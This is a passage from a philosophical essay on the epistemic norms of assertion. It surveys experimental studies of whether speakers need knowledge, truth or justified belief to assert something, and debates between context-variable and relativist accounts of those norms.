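| The story doesn't mention this | 62.5% | 87.8% |

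Reuter and Brössel concluded that speakers need justified belief, not knowledge, to assert something. In two further pairs of stories, 91% and 81% of participants permitted a false remark backed by good evidence, but only 26% and 17% permitted a true remark from someone who had forgotten the evidence against it.

The difference between the rows of the table is doubtful. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri (2021) tested the original story on 210 Americans, with and without the sentence about the inventory's imperfections, and found that the sentence made no difference. About 19% thought Maria should claim to have the watch when she didn't have it, and 93% thought so when she did. Reuter and Brössel had also changed other details, such as having Maria speak before participants judged her.

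The difference between the columns is harder to dismiss. Turri replies to the worry about "should" that truth still strongly affected people's judgements in other experiments after allowing for practical considerations. But if Maria's aim is to tell the truth, whether she achieves it depends on whether what she says is true, so a statistical adjustment can't easily separate the effect of truth from the effect of achieving her aim.

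Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, asked people what they meant when they said that Maria shouldn't claim to have the watch. Graham (2023) reports the figures in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*. Of 202 participants, 180 said that she shouldn't make the claim. Half of these 180 had to choose between two explanations, and 64% of them said that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth even if she broke no rule, while 35% said that she would also break a rule. So most were giving advice, but a sizeable minority seemed to think that a rule requires truth.

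Marsili and Wiegmann next had Maria answer her guest and asked about her answer in the past tense, because it is too late to advise someone who has already spoken. 82% agreed that she should have told her guest she had the watch. In a separate group, 73% disagreed that she should *not* have said so. Similar stories about a mislabelled bag of coffee, a friend's car and a cancelled concert produced even larger majorities in the speaker's favour.

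### A clock, a Buick and a departure gate

In *The norm of assertion: Empirical data*, Kneer (2018) varied both the facts of the case and the wording of the question. In the first experiment, 337 Americans read about June, who reads the time from a station platform clock and tells it to a friend on the phone. When the clock had stopped but happened to be right, only about a third of participants thought June knew the time, yet 93% thought it appropriate or permissible for her to say it. When the clock had stopped and was wrong, 85% still thought it appropriate or permissible, and 65% thought she *should* say it.

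A second experiment, with 350 participants, concerned Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. In one version, she now drives a Mercedes, but Bob doesn't know this. Of those who read this version, 90% thought it would be appropriate for Bob to say that Jill drives an American car, and 65% thought he should.

To test whether speakers need only be sincere, as these results might suggest, Kneer told 149 people about Carlos, who is waiting at an airport when an elderly woman asks where the flight to Paris leaves from. He tells her gate 24. If he had read this on the departures board, 93% approved of his answer. If he only had a hunch, 16% approved, although 85% accepted that he believed what he said. Kneer concluded that speakers need justified belief. The hunch result alone doesn't favour that norm over the knowledge norm, which also forbids Carlos's answer. The evidence against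 the knowledge norm comes from the cases of June and Bob.

June's lucky clock matters only if ordinary people deny that she knows the time. Turri and colleagues found that participants judged a lucky true belief in much the same way as ordinary knowledge. A later *Registered Replication Report*, with 4,724 participants in 19 regions, found that luck does affect whether people attribute knowledge. The report covered only judgments about knowledge, not judgments about what someone may assert.

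Turri, in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion* (2018), found a flaw in Kneer's questions. Participants could say that Bob "really knows" or "merely believes" that Jill's car is American, but could answer only yes or no when asked whether he should say so. Turri gave Bob's story to 201 Americans with matching options for both questions. When the options were "should" and "should not", 93% of those who read the version where Bob's belief is false thought he should say it, and 60% thought he knew it. When the options were "actually should" and "only thinks he should", 22% thought he actually should, and 2% thought he "actually knows". Turri argues that plain options lead many people to answer from Bob's point of view.

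This is a good reason not to take such answers too literally, since almost everyone who credited Bob with knowledge must have noticed that the car was German. But it doesn't undermine Kneer's comparison with truth, because participants understood that Bob's claim was false and most still approved of it. The word "actually" also doesn't turn advice into a rule, since what Bob actually should do may just be whatever would give his wife the right answer.

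Turri's own results also show an odd gap. With plain options, 93% thought that Bob should say something false, but only 19% thought that Maria should. The factive norms forbid both remarks and the justification norm allows both, so something else in the stories or questions must explain the difference.

Defenders of the justification norm usually assume that a speaker's justification stays the same whether or not the claim is true. Turri (2021) tested this by asking 399 Americans whether Maria's evidence justified her in saying that she had the watch. Nearly everybody said it did when she had the watch, compared with 40% when she didn't. In the ­latter case, 71% said that it justified her in *thinking* that she had it. Some people may therefore use "justified" roughly as Littlejohn does, so that a false belief can't be justified. However, Kneer's participants mostly called Bob's false belief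 justified, so this too seems to depend on the case. The gap between saying and thinking also conflicts with Schechter's suggestion that belief has the stricter standard.

### Three countries

Nearly all these participants were American. In *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, Kneer (2021) therefore presented Bob's and Carlos's stories to people in those countries in their own languages. The first study had 461 participants and the second had 575. Each figure is the share of participants who approved of the assertion.

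| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob should say that Jill drives an American car, though she doesn't | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| Carlos names the gate after reading the board | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Carlos names the gate on a hunch | 12% | 7% | 2% |

The differences between countries weren't statistically significant. Kneer concluded that justified belief is the norm in all three, but thought it was too early to call the norm universal, particularly without evidence from small-scale societies.

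Turri cites experiments with Korean speakers in support of the knowledge rule. Both sides have found that people in different countries answer alike. This is some evidence against wide cultural variation, but it can't show which norm people share, because a question with two meanings may keep both in translation.

### Did Maria break a rule unintentionally?

Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that participants who approve of a false remark are only excusing it, since people often deny that a blameless person has broken a rule. In Turri's first set of experiments, for example, Doreen is speeding because a mechanic accidentally made her speedometer inaccurate. All the participants had just agreed that she was over the limit, but only 49% thought anything was incorrect about her speed, and 97% said that nobody should criticise her.

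Other participants read about Robert, who tells his dinner guests that he has an 1804 silver dollar in his library, not knowing that a thief has just taken it. The answers were almost the same. Although 96% wouldn't criticise him, 46% saw something incorrect in his remark.

Turri inferred from the resemblance that Robert, like Doreen, had broken a rule. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, reply that "correct" can also mean "true", so people who called Robert's remark incorrect may have meant only that the coin was gone. They add that even if excuses lead about half of people to overlook a broken rule, that doesn't explain why three-quarters or more approve of false assertions in the later studies.

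A more direct test uses Benton's point that people readily say a blameless person broke a rule unintentionally. In a case like Doreen's, over 90% said so. Marsili and Wiegmann offered the same option to the 155 people who had approved of Maria's false remark, and only about 10% chose it. The other 139 said that she had broken no rule, since she had the best reasons to believe what she said.

The phrase "rules of conversation" in that question might have been too abstract, so Marsili and Wiegmann tried a plainer version. Of the people who thought Maria's remark permissible, 74% said that her responsibility was to answer based on the evidence she had. The other 26% said that it was to tell the truth, but that she had an excuse. Excuses may therefore explain some of the approval, but probably not most of it.

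### A community's rule and the right rule

Graham reads these experiments as being about a social norm, a rule that members of a community accept and enforce through praise, blame and sometimes punishment. Questionnaires are reasonable evidence of such a rule, though what people say about a stranger in a story may differ from how they treat a real speaker. Kneer and Marsili describe experiments by Pozzi and Mazzarella that come closer to measuring enforcement. Confident speakers who had good evidence but turned out to be wrong kept their reputations, while those who were right without good evidence lost some credibility.

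Graham thinks people permit assertions backed by good reasons but regard knowledge as the standard for the *best* assertions, since the point of telling people things is often to give them knowledge. This explains much of the effect of wording, because "should" tends to draw out the higher standard and "permitted" the lower one. Turri defended a similar view in 2014 and later gave it up, but still thinks the knowledge rule has exceptions. Turri points out that parents should pay attention to their children but don't break this rule by sleeping. So even if Turri is right about what people think, that wouldn't establish Williamson's rule, because Williamson's rule forbids every assertion made without knowledge.

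Williamson could reply that communities don't enforce every rule that makes a practice what it is. Graham's own example is basketball, where professional referees rarely enforce the rules against contact. But Williamson also uses ordinary habits, such as asking "How do you know?", as evidence for the knowledge norm. Without independent evidence that people are lenient, it would be arbitrary to trust their challenges to speakers but dismiss their approval as leniency. Marsili and Wiegmann looked for such evidence and found little.

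Even if every community in the world enforced the same norm, it might not be a good one. If people everywhere allowed each other to assert whatever their horoscopes predicted, they would share a norm but constantly mislead each other. Reuter and Brössel therefore distinguish the norm a society has from the norm it should have, and they expect the latter to depend partly on the society's epistemic goals.

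Suppose instead that Germans had demanded certainty from Carlos while Americans had accepted a hunch. This wouldn't show that the right standard is relative, since one community might have the worse rule, or errors might do more harm in one community than in the other. A visitor from Japan could correctly report what each community demands without settling which demand, if either, Carlos ought to meet.

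## Does the standard for asserting change with the situation?

Defenders of the knowledge norm and most of their critics agree that one epistemic norm governs all assertions, and disagree only about which one. Williamson gave little argument for this single-norm assumption. *Knowledge and its Limits* concedes that there might be several rules, but adds that "a simple account of assertion would be theoretically satisfying, if it worked". DeRose, who also accepts the knowledge norm, called the assumption "little more than an item of faith", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports.

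Simplicity is a fair reason to try a single rule first. But Carter points out in *Assertion, Uniqueness and Epistemic Hypocrisy* that it doesn't justify how philosophers usually conduct the debate. They compare the knowledge, truth and justification norms and declare the best one *the* norm of assertion, when it might be the norm for only some assertions.

### The cook's two guests

The cook in the earlier example half remembers making the curry for a vegan dinner. If this memory makes it 95% likely that the curry contains no cheese, then in a hundred such dinners, about five guests would eat cheese after hearing that there was none. That hardly matters if they only dislike cheese, but it is a catastrophe if they have a deadly allergy. This is why the same remark seems fine to make to the first kind of guest and reckless to make to the second.

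This is awkward for a fixed knowledge norm. The cook has the same evidence both times, so a cook who knows there is no cheese one time presumably knows it the other time too. Under the norm, a cook who knows may reassure both guests and a cook who doesn't know shouldn't flatly reassure either, even though one guest is allergic and the other just dislikes cheese.

DeRose keeps the knowledge norm by arguing that the standard for "knows" varies with context. As Turri sets out the argument in *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism*, a speaker is well enough placed to assert something if and only if they know it, and whether they are well enough placed varies with context, so what it takes for "the cook knows" to be true varies too. Other philosophers hold that high stakes can deprive a person of knowledge. Both views fit the knowledge norm to the curry case by changing what counts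 as knowing, which many defenders of the norm would rather not do.

Mikkel Gerken, Sanford Goldberg and Rachel McKinnon hold that the norm itself requires different things in different contexts. *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* explains that Gerken requires a degree of support that is "adequate" for the conversation. Goldberg requires speakers to meet an epistemic condition set by the context, and McKinnon requires supportive reasons together with the right features of context. On all three views, a speaker may need less than knowledge in some conversations and more in others.

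Unless someone explains what makes support "adequate", the norm can fit any intuition after the fact. The curry case suggests that adequacy depends on how much harm the hearer would suffer by relying on a false assertion. That claim is substantial and can be tested on other cases.

Williamson explains casual remarks differently. In his view, people who say things they don't quite know in relaxed conversation do break the knowledge norm, but others tolerate it. This would account for the cook's remark to the first guest, but not for why a cook who did know would need anything more before speaking to the second.

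### The doctor who hadn't seen the scans

A threshold concerns how much support a speaker has, but Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, argue that the kind of support matters too. They rely on Lackey's case of Matilda, an experienced oncologist. Scans for a patient named Derek arrive on her day off. Nancy, a competent medical student, reads them and has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer.

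What Matilda says is true, and she seems to know it, since people learn things from reliable colleagues all the time. Yet Lackey thinks she wasn't in a position to say it. Carter and Gordon think she lacked an understanding of why this was the diagnosis. On their view, she didn't need to understand cancer in general, since Derek wouldn't mind hearing the result from someone whose only skill was reading tests for pancreatic cancer. If Carter and Gordon are right, some assertions require knowledge and others require understanding, so no single norm covers them all.

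Peter Milne objects that Matilda failed in her job as a doctor but that nothing was wrong with her epistemic standing. Lackey replies that this reverses the explanation. The medical profession expects specialists to examine the evidence themselves because secondhand verdicts aren't good enough for patients, and such verdicts would be no better if the profession allowed them.

Benton is more cautious about what the case shows, and asks whether we always expect experts to give an opinion they formed by examining the evidence themselves, whether they must be able to explain it to the patient, and whether they may rely on a colleague when time is short. Carter later admitted having no good answers and being less confident in the example as a result.

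In *Assertion: Knowledge Is Enough*, Mona Simion (2016) changes the case so that Matilda hears the diagnosis from Dr Jones, the head of the ward, instead of from a student. Her knowledge is just as second-hand, and she understands the scans no better, but now it seems fine for her to tell Derek. This suggests that Derek needed a more reliable verdict rather than a different kind of support, which would make the case much like that of the allergic guest. Matilda still couldn't answer if Derek asked what the scans showed, but that is a reason for her to read them before the appointment and doesn't show that telling him the diagnosis was improper.

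### Advice the speaker wouldn't take

Carter therefore tries a different argument. Irene has a child and wants a husky. Her friend Nina hears from an adoption agency that a husky called Nymeria is safe around children, and tells Irene, who adopts the dog. In one version, Nina would have adopted Nymeria herself based on what the agency said, but couldn't afford the fee. In the other, she could afford it, but wouldn't have adopted any husky without better evidence that it was safe.

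Carter thinks only the second Nina says something improper. Irene would be annoyed to find out that Nina wouldn't act on her own claim, as you might be if a friend recommended an accountant they wouldn't trust with their own taxes. The example challenges the justification norm, because Nina has good evidence in both versions. To challenge the knowledge norm, Carter strengthens the evidence until Nina knows the dog is safe, but keeps her unwilling to act on it. If her assertion is still improper, then knowing something isn't always enough to make it proper to assert.

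Carter suggests speakers should assert only what they accept on grounds they would themselves act on. This can't be the only rule either. Joe tells his friend Lionel, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, that drinking alcohol with it is perfectly safe. Joe would happily do so himself, but his only evidence is that his grandfather does. Carter concludes that we should expect different epistemic rules to apply in different cases.

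Carter's argument depends on Nina's fault being epistemic, which Carter supports by saying that better evidence would remove it. But the first version of the story removes the fault by making Nina more willing to act, without giving her better evidence. The second Nina may just be unusually nervous about dogs, in which case her assertion is as good a guide for Irene as the first Nina's. Irene seems to be complaining that Nina kept quiet about a doubt Irene would have wanted to hear. That is a failure of candour, and it doesn't show that Nina needed more than knowledge to make her assertion.

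### Asserting and guaranteeing

Turri thinks the situation changes the kind of act the speaker performs, not the standard for asserting. A family walks to a mailbox within sight of their front door. One asks whether the door is locked, and another, remembering the click of the key, says, "Yes, it's locked." When the first suggests that this might be a mistake, the other repeats, "It's locked." In a second version, they are driving off for a week's holiday after a series of burglaries. The first points out how much they could lose and adds that the bolt sometimes clicks without locking. The other answers, "I think it's locked, but I'd better go back and check."

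According to Turri, saying "It's locked" on the walk is an assertion, but repeating it in the car would be a guarantee. The same words can be used to perform different speech acts. "The defendant entered the building before dusk" is sworn testimony when a witness says it under oath, but not when a neighbour says it over the fence. Turri ranks guesses, conjectures, assertions and guarantees by how much credibility the speaker stakes on them, and compares this to paying a deposit. Speakers who stake more must meet a stricter requirement or lose what they staked. A conjecture requires less than knowledge, an assertion requires knowledge, and a guarantee requires more, perhaps knowing that one knows. These requirements stay the same in every situation.

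On this account, a cook who tells an allergic guest that there is no cheese in the curry is giving a guarantee, and a vague memory isn't enough to support one. If the cook says the same thing to a guest who just dislikes cheese, it is an assertion, or perhaps only a conjecture.

The door example is less clear than the curry example, since the remark about the bolt may be new evidence that the click is a weaker sign than it seemed. There is also some doubt about the ranking. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, observes that if I don't make dinner, you can complain more if I promised to than if I merely said I would. But promising didn't require better evidence that I would make it. Swearing that something is true may likewise give the hearer a stronger complaint without requiring stronger evidence. Simion even argues that conjecture requires more than assertion, which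 would partly reverse Turri's scale.

Turri allows that a guarantee might just be an emphatic assertion, and thinks his account would survive this. But his account would then be hard to distinguish from Gerken's. Turri's would say that speakers need more support to assert something more emphatically, and Gerken's says that they need more when the conversation calls for it. The two could still disagree about a guest who never mentions the allergy. Nobody has asked the cook for a guarantee, so on Turri's view the cook has probably just made an assertion. But if the danger itself is what matters, the cook still needed more support.

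### Does assertion have a norm of its own?

Greenberg thinks that the special norm for assertion that philosophers have been looking for doesn't exist. People criticise all sorts of actions for resting on poor beliefs. In 2017 the British prime minister Theresa May called an early election to increase her majority, but she lost it. One could say to her, "You shouldn't have called an election, because you didn't have enough evidence that you would gain seats." This criticises her action, not just her belief. If you tell a tourist that the station is round the corner, you are also acting on a belief, so "You shouldn't have said that if you didn't know" can be the same kind of criticism. A general norm against acting on epistemically faulty beliefs would explain it, without any special norm for assertion.

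This also naturally explains why stakes matter. In Jessica Brown's example, Sally is waiting for a train and has seen from the timetable that the next one is an express. She would prefer an express but doesn't much mind, so it is reasonable for her to board. Then a stranger tells her that it is crucial for him to catch an express. Brown thinks Sally isn't well enough placed to tell him that the next train is an express, and infers that assertion and other actions have different standards. Greenberg replies that boarding the train and advising the stranger are simply two actions, and that more depends on the second. The cook's two remarks are likewise two actions.

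Greenberg applies this only to sincere assertions, and counts that as an advantage. If someone lies to protect people hiding under the floorboards, it would be bizarre to complain that the liar doesn't know the space is empty. Stella, the creationist who teaches her pupils about evolution, is a harder case because she doesn't act on a belief that what she says is true. Greenberg suggests that her assertion is right because of her duties as a teacher. Lackey could answer that it fulfils those duties because the evidence supports it.

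Greenberg leaves open whether the general norm requires knowledge, truth or justification, so the old debate can continue as a debate about action. Herman Cappelen's view is more radical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he uses the way expectations vary between contexts to argue that "assertion" doesn't name any kind of act that people perform, and we don't need the category to explain how they use language.

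The variation alone doesn't establish this. If an act is an assertion because a particular norm governs it, and that norm varies, then the cook's two remarks may have too little in common to count as the same kind of act. But one could instead identify assertions as, for example, claims that something is true, and then ask what norms apply to them. That also seems closer to how people understand each other, since they can usually tell that someone is claiming something before they consider whether the person was entitled to claim it.

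### A carsick passenger

Simion defends a single knowledge norm for assertion by comparing it to a speed limit. Suppose you are driving a child through a city where the limit is 50 kilometres an hour. If the child gets carsick at that speed, you should slow down. If the child urgently needs a hospital, you should perhaps go faster. In both cases, concern for the child overrides the traffic rule without changing it. Likewise, the support a speaker needs for an assertion, all things considered, may vary with the situation, but the epistemic norm always requires knowledge, no more and no less.

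In another of Brown's cases, a man knows for weeks that his friend's wife is having an affair, but says nothing until he is absolutely sure, because telling his friend would damage the marriage. Brown takes this to show that knowledge isn't always enough for assertion. On her view, any norm that affects how much support a speaker needs is an epistemic norm. Simion replies that a norm can mention knowledge without being epistemic. For example, "Don't jump in the lake unless you know how to swim" is about staying alive. Simion argues that whether a norm is epistemic depends on the goal it serves, and the man's extra caution serves to protect his friend.

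Brown could answer that the extra support also has an epistemic purpose, since the husband might not believe the friend, and so wouldn't learn the truth, unless the friend could back up the claim. Simion thinks this would demand too much. Children often can't explain how they know things, and most adults couldn't say how they learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but they don't have to keep quiet about what they know whenever something important is at stake.

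Aidan McGlynn adds a test. If the friend's only problem were insufficient evidence, a weaker claim should have been acceptable, but telling the husband that his wife *might* be having an affair would hardly have been better. The test gives a different result for the curry. The cook should tell the allergic guest, "I think there's no cheese in it, but I'm not certain." So the cook's mistake does seem to be claiming more than the evidence supports. Simion can still say that better evidence is required in order to keep the guest alive, but the curry is a harder case for her than the affair.

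The guest who merely dislikes cheese raises another difficulty. If the cook's half-memory falls short of knowledge, the casual reassurance breaks the norm, so something must override the norm or excuse the breach. Urgency does so in Williamson's example, where someone shouts "That is your train" without knowing that it is, because there is no time to check. But the cook was in no such hurry and could easily have said "I don't think so". A better explanation may be that people tolerate the breach, as Williamson says of casual talk. In that case there should be some sign that they regard it as a breach, but few of the people Marsili and Wiegmann asked about Maria's watch saw one.

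Simion and Gerken can give the cook the same advice. They disagree over whether to call the allergic guest's extra protection an epistemic requirement, and *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* raises the possibility that "epistemic norm" has no single precise meaning. To that extent, their dispute is about words. But Simion also holds that knowledge is what makes an assertion epistemically proper in every context, and the curry case gives no independent reason to believe that.

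### What puts a norm in force?

Peter Pagin asks what puts a norm of assertion in force. For comparison, moving a king and a rook in a certain way counts as castling only if the rules of chess are in force. The question applies to all these norms, whether fixed or variable, and Pagin and Neri Marsili discuss three answers to it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

If the community accepts the norm, its acceptance must be tacit and hard to discover by introspection, since philosophers who have thought about it for years still disagree. Chess players, by contrast, settle what the rules are by looking in the rule book, not by consulting their intuitions about odd positions. If the norm instead applies to every assertion as a matter of metaphysical fact, whatever speakers think, it is unclear how this fact could influence what anybody says. And if each speaker has their own norm, people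 with different norms should regularly misunderstand one another, which doesn't seem to happen.

Simion and Christoph Kelp reply that philosophers disagree only about general principles and that speakers agree about particular cases. Pagin and Marsili answer that philosophers also disagree about what the cases show and about whether an excuse can explain an intuition away. That is true, but speakers could still tacitly accept a norm. Native speakers follow rules of grammar they can't state, and linguists argue about how to state them. The surveys give some support to this comparison, since people in three countries gave similar answers about Bob and Carlos. They give less support to the idea that people tacitly accept the knowledge norm in particular.

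Greenberg's view largely avoids the question, because a norm against acting on poor beliefs applies without a special convention about assertion. Simion can appeal to what assertion is for. If its main epistemic purpose is to give hearers knowledge, speakers have a reason to know what they assert, whether or not anyone has agreed on a rule. But that purpose doesn't obviously explain why every assertion must meet the same requirement.

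### Variable but objective

A standard that varies with the speaker's situation is still not a matter of opinion. Let *t* be the support that a speaker needs. On a fixed norm, *t* is the same for every assertion. On a variable norm, *t* = *f*(*s*), where *s* is the speaker's situation, including what the hearer stands to lose. Similarly, the right dose of a medicine can depend on a child's weight without depending on who reads the label. If two people disagree about how much support the cook needed before speaking to each guest, at least one of them is wrong about *f* or about the facts of the dinner. The norm-relativism that Greenough defends also needs a variable for the situation of the person judging.

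A variable norm can also be objective in the sense that it depends on facts the speaker has no way of knowing. If *s* includes the allergy itself, and not just what the cook has heard about it, then a cook whose guest never mentions the allergy can break the norm without being able to tell.

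## Could the standard depend on who is judging?

A rule can require the cook to have more support for a claim when a guest has an allergy and still give every judge the same verdict on what the cook said. The lawyer who attacks the breakfast remark a month later is a harder case. The speaker's situation at breakfast can no longer change, so under a rule that depends only on that situation, either the lawyer is right or the friend, who thought the remark was fine, is right. On Greenough's norm-relativism, the remark was correct by the friend's standard and incorrect by the lawyer's, and there is no further fact about which standard the speaker had to meet.

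### Before and after the thieves

Once the friend has mentioned thieves, "My car is parked outside" no longer seems proper to say, although the speaker's evidence is the same. "I know that my car is parked outside" also becomes improper, and "I don't know that it's parked outside" now seems proper. Greenough calls these observations the variability data.

These changes alone give no special role to the judge. Perhaps people need more support once the conversation has turned to thieves, and the speaker's own situation explains the change. But the speaker may also look back at a remark made before thieves came up and say, "It was incorrect to say that the car was outside." If the remark was proper when it was made, a rule that looks only at the speaker's situation then implies that the speaker is now wrong to condemn it. The case for relativism rests on these backward-looking verdicts, which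 are called the re-evaluation data.

Both sets of data require that the speaker learns nothing new. Greenough contrasts the car case with one about a poor friend, John. I say that I know John will never be rich, you tell me that he has just bought a lottery ticket, and I back down. That isn't puzzling, because I have learned something. Greenough also thinks that parked cars differ from lottery tickets, though Vogel and others treat them as the same kind of case. Someone who holds a ticket in a fair lottery has evidence that it could easily win, whereas a driver who has heard that thieves take one car in ten thousand has no evidence that they could easily have taken this one, since they may be at work in another part of town. So the driver can know where the car is, even though nobody can know from the odds that a ticket has lost.

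### Two theories of "knows"

Contextualists about "knows" think the word works rather like "tall". If Joe calls Chiara tall, meaning tall for a ten-year-old, and Sarah says she isn't tall, meaning tall for a grown woman, they don't disagree. Likewise, before the reminder, "I know that the car is outside" means that the speaker knows this by a relaxed standard. After the reminder, "I don't know that it's outside" means that the speaker doesn't know it by a stricter standard, so both statements can be true. If we add the knowledge norm, the speaker could properly say "The car is outside" before the reminder but not after it.

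Contextualism explains the variability data but not the re-evaluation data, because it implies that a speaker should stand by the earlier remark. In a 2004 draft, *The Assessment Sensitivity of Knowledge Attributions*, the philosopher John MacFarlane compares such a speaker to a train passenger who says, "It's very urban here," while passing some factories. A minute later, in the suburbs, the passenger says, "It's not very urban here," and sees no reason to take back the first statement.

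People don't seem to treat "know" in this way. In another of MacFarlane's examples, Sam tells a court that he knew on 10 December that his car was in his driveway. The judge asks whether he could rule out theft. Sam admits that he couldn't, and then concedes that he didn't know. If contextualism were right, he could have replied that his first answer was true by the standards that applied before the judge mentioned theft. That reply would have helped him, because the judge was hinting at perjury, but MacFarlane expects that most people in Sam's position would concede that they didn't know.

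MacFarlane's own theory is truth-relativism about "knows". The word always stands for the same relation between a person and a fact, but whether the person has that relation depends on the standards of whoever is judging. Combined with the knowledge norm, this makes the breakfast remark correct by the friend's standards and incorrect by the lawyer's, which seems necessary to explain the re-evaluation data.

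Greenough agrees that this combination fits all the data, but he objects that a truth-relativist has to make truth depend on the judge's standards as well. Normally, once we know who said a sentence and when, its truth depends only on what it says and how things are.

### What should a speaker aim at?

Anyone who holds that a remark can be correct for one judge and incorrect for another has to answer a challenge from the philosopher Gareth Evans, which Greenough quotes. Evans considered theories on which an utterance is correct now and incorrect later, and asked of the speaker, "What should he aim at, or take others to be aiming at?" If there is an answer, the speaker either achieves that aim or doesn't, so the remark seems to be correct for everyone or incorrect for everyone. If there is no answer, the theory can't help anyone decide what to say.

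Max Kölbel, another relativist, proposes that it is a mistake to assert what isn't true from your own perspective. This gives the speaker something to aim for, but Greenough objects that it also gives Evans the single verdict he wanted, because only the speaker's perspective at breakfast counts, not the lawyer's. Kölbel admits that the proposal is also incomplete. If truth were all a remark needed to be correct, every incorrect remark would be false. So if "The car is outside" became incorrect when the friend mentioned thieves, the car would have to be gone, but mentioning thieves doesn't change where the car is.

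MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, stops looking for a target and asks what people commit themselves to by asserting something. He considers three possible commitments:

- to withdraw the assertion if someone shows that it is untrue
- to give reasons for it if someone appropriately challenges it
- to accept some responsibility if someone relies on it and it proves untrue

He thinks everyone should accept the commitment to withdraw. Someone who says "I admit that it wasn't true, but I stand by it" isn't really making assertions. He is less sure that everyone who asserts something must be ready to give reasons, since that expectation may be a habit of philosophy seminars. As for responsibility, if you cancel your appointments and cross town for a talk that isn't taking place, you expect an apology from the person who told you about it.

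MacFarlane then makes the commitment to withdraw depend on the speaker's standards at the time of the challenge, not at the time of the remark. He compares this to a commitment to refill a pitcher whenever it is empty, which makes sense even though nobody knows in advance when it will apply. A speaker who says "I know that the car is outside" must therefore take it back once someone has mentioned thieves. Taking a remark back needn't mean admitting a fault. In an example from MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), you have good evidence that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch and say so. Then Aunt Sally rings to say that he has broken his leg. You take back what you said, but it was reasonable to say it.

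This account explains well why Sam gives in. As Greenough points out, it explains less well what is wrong with the plain remark "The car is outside", because nobody has shown that remark to be untrue. The commitment to give reasons would explain what is wrong with it, but that is the commitment MacFarlane doubts. Greenough also worries that this commitment demands too much of small children, who make assertions they can't defend, though he allows that "I'm pretty sure" might count as a defence.

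Greenough also raises an objection about belief. A driver who lies awake thinking about thieves may stop feeling entitled to believe that the car is outside, and may decide that it was wrong to believe it earlier. No assertion is involved, so a theory about what speakers commit themselves to can't explain this. Greenough concludes that the real explanation is a relativist knowledge norm for both belief and assertion. MacFarlane agrees that nothing in belief corresponds to retracting an assertion, but infers that we have to look at assertion to understand what relative truth is.

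Greenough thinks the relativist can meet Evans's challenge without giving up targets. If Evans is assuming that correctness must be the same for every judge, he is assuming that relativism is false, and so has no argument against it. If he is asking for guidance, the relativist can tell speakers to get things right from their own perspective. Evans might reply that everybody then has to accept the verdict "correct from the speaker's perspective". Greenough agrees but thinks this is harmless, because the lawyer can accept that the remark was correct from the breakfast perspective while also judging it incorrect from the courtroom's.

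Advising speakers to meet their own present standard is better than the alternatives, though it may sound rather thin. MacFarlane considers these alternatives for the truth norm, and similar points apply here. Speakers could say hardly anything about parked cars if they had to satisfy every possible judge, and almost anything if satisfying any one judge were enough. Requiring them to satisfy most judges is no better, since there are probably infinitely many possible judges, and it isn't clear why the majority should decide.

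### The norm-relativist rules

The support a speaker needs was earlier written as *t* = *f*(*s*), where *s* is the speaker's situation. On Greenough's view, it also depends on the context of assessment, *a*, so *t* = *f*(*s*, *a*). The simplest version sorts epistemic positions into weak, normal and strong. An assertion is correct by low standards if and only if the speaker's position is normal or strong, and correct by high standards if and only if it is strong. Someone who guesses where the car is has a weak position, and the driver who remembers parking it has a normal one. The driver's remark is therefore correct by low standards and incorrect by high standards, even though the driver's position is the same in both cases.

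It isn't obvious what makes a position normal. Greenough suggests that we find out by asking which assertions seem proper by each standard. But then we call the driver's position normal because the remark passes one test and fails the other, so we can't use its being normal to explain why. He accordingly also states the rules in more familiar terms. The low rule is that an assertion of p is correct if and only if the speaker is justified in believing p, which here means that p is highly probable on the speaker's evidence. For the high rule he considers three versions, on which the speaker must:

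- know p
- be justified in believing that they know p
- know that they know p

He thinks the low rule suits the pub and the high rule suits legal settings. The two rules can also give different results when nobody is worrying about thieves. If thieves took the car at 3 a.m., the breakfast remark was correct by the low rule but incorrect by any high rule that requires knowledge.

The table compares the main options, assuming that the speaker knows where the car is by ordinary standards.

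| View | Breakfast remark, judged before the reminder | Breakfast remark, judged after it | The same words repeated after the reminder | Does the standard for "knows" shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge norm, fixed "knows" | correct | correct | correct | no |
| Knowledge norm, contextualism | correct | correct | incorrect | yes, with the speaker |
| Knowledge norm, truth-relativism | correct | incorrect | incorrect | yes, with the judge |
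| Norm-relativism | correct | incorrect | incorrect | no, if the view works as intended |

Norm-relativism gives the same verdicts on the remark as truth-relativism, but it doesn't change ordinary semantics. "The car is outside" is true if the car is outside, whoever is judging. The truth of "The speaker knows that the car is outside" doesn't depend on the judge either. Only the rule for asserting varies, and a theory of what sentences mean doesn't have to include that rule. Greenough thinks this gives his view a "distinct edge".

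The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because people also make assertions about whether assertions are correct. Suppose the lawyer says, "That remark was incorrect," and the friend replies, "No, it was correct." They might mean "incorrect by the standards of a court" and "correct by the standards of breakfast conversation". Ordinary semantics can handle that, but then they aren't contradicting each other, any more than Joe and Sarah are about Chiara. Or they might be disputing a single proposition that is true as one of them assesses it and false as the other does. That preserves the disagreement, but it is truth-relativism about "correct" instead of "knows". Greenough's reply to Evans suggests that he would choose the first option. He would then have to explain why the lawyer and the friend think they disagree, and MacFarlane raises the same kind of difficulty for contextualists about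 "knows".

MacFarlane later raised a related worry about rules that are relative to a judge. An example would be a single pass, in one televised football game, that broke a rule when judged from Australia but not when judged from America. The different rules of American and Australian football are not an example, he says, because those are two different games. He thinks we could understand such a case only if we already understood how "That pass was legal" could be true from one place and not from the other. He is discussing a relativised truth norm, not Greenough's theory, but the problem seems to be the same.

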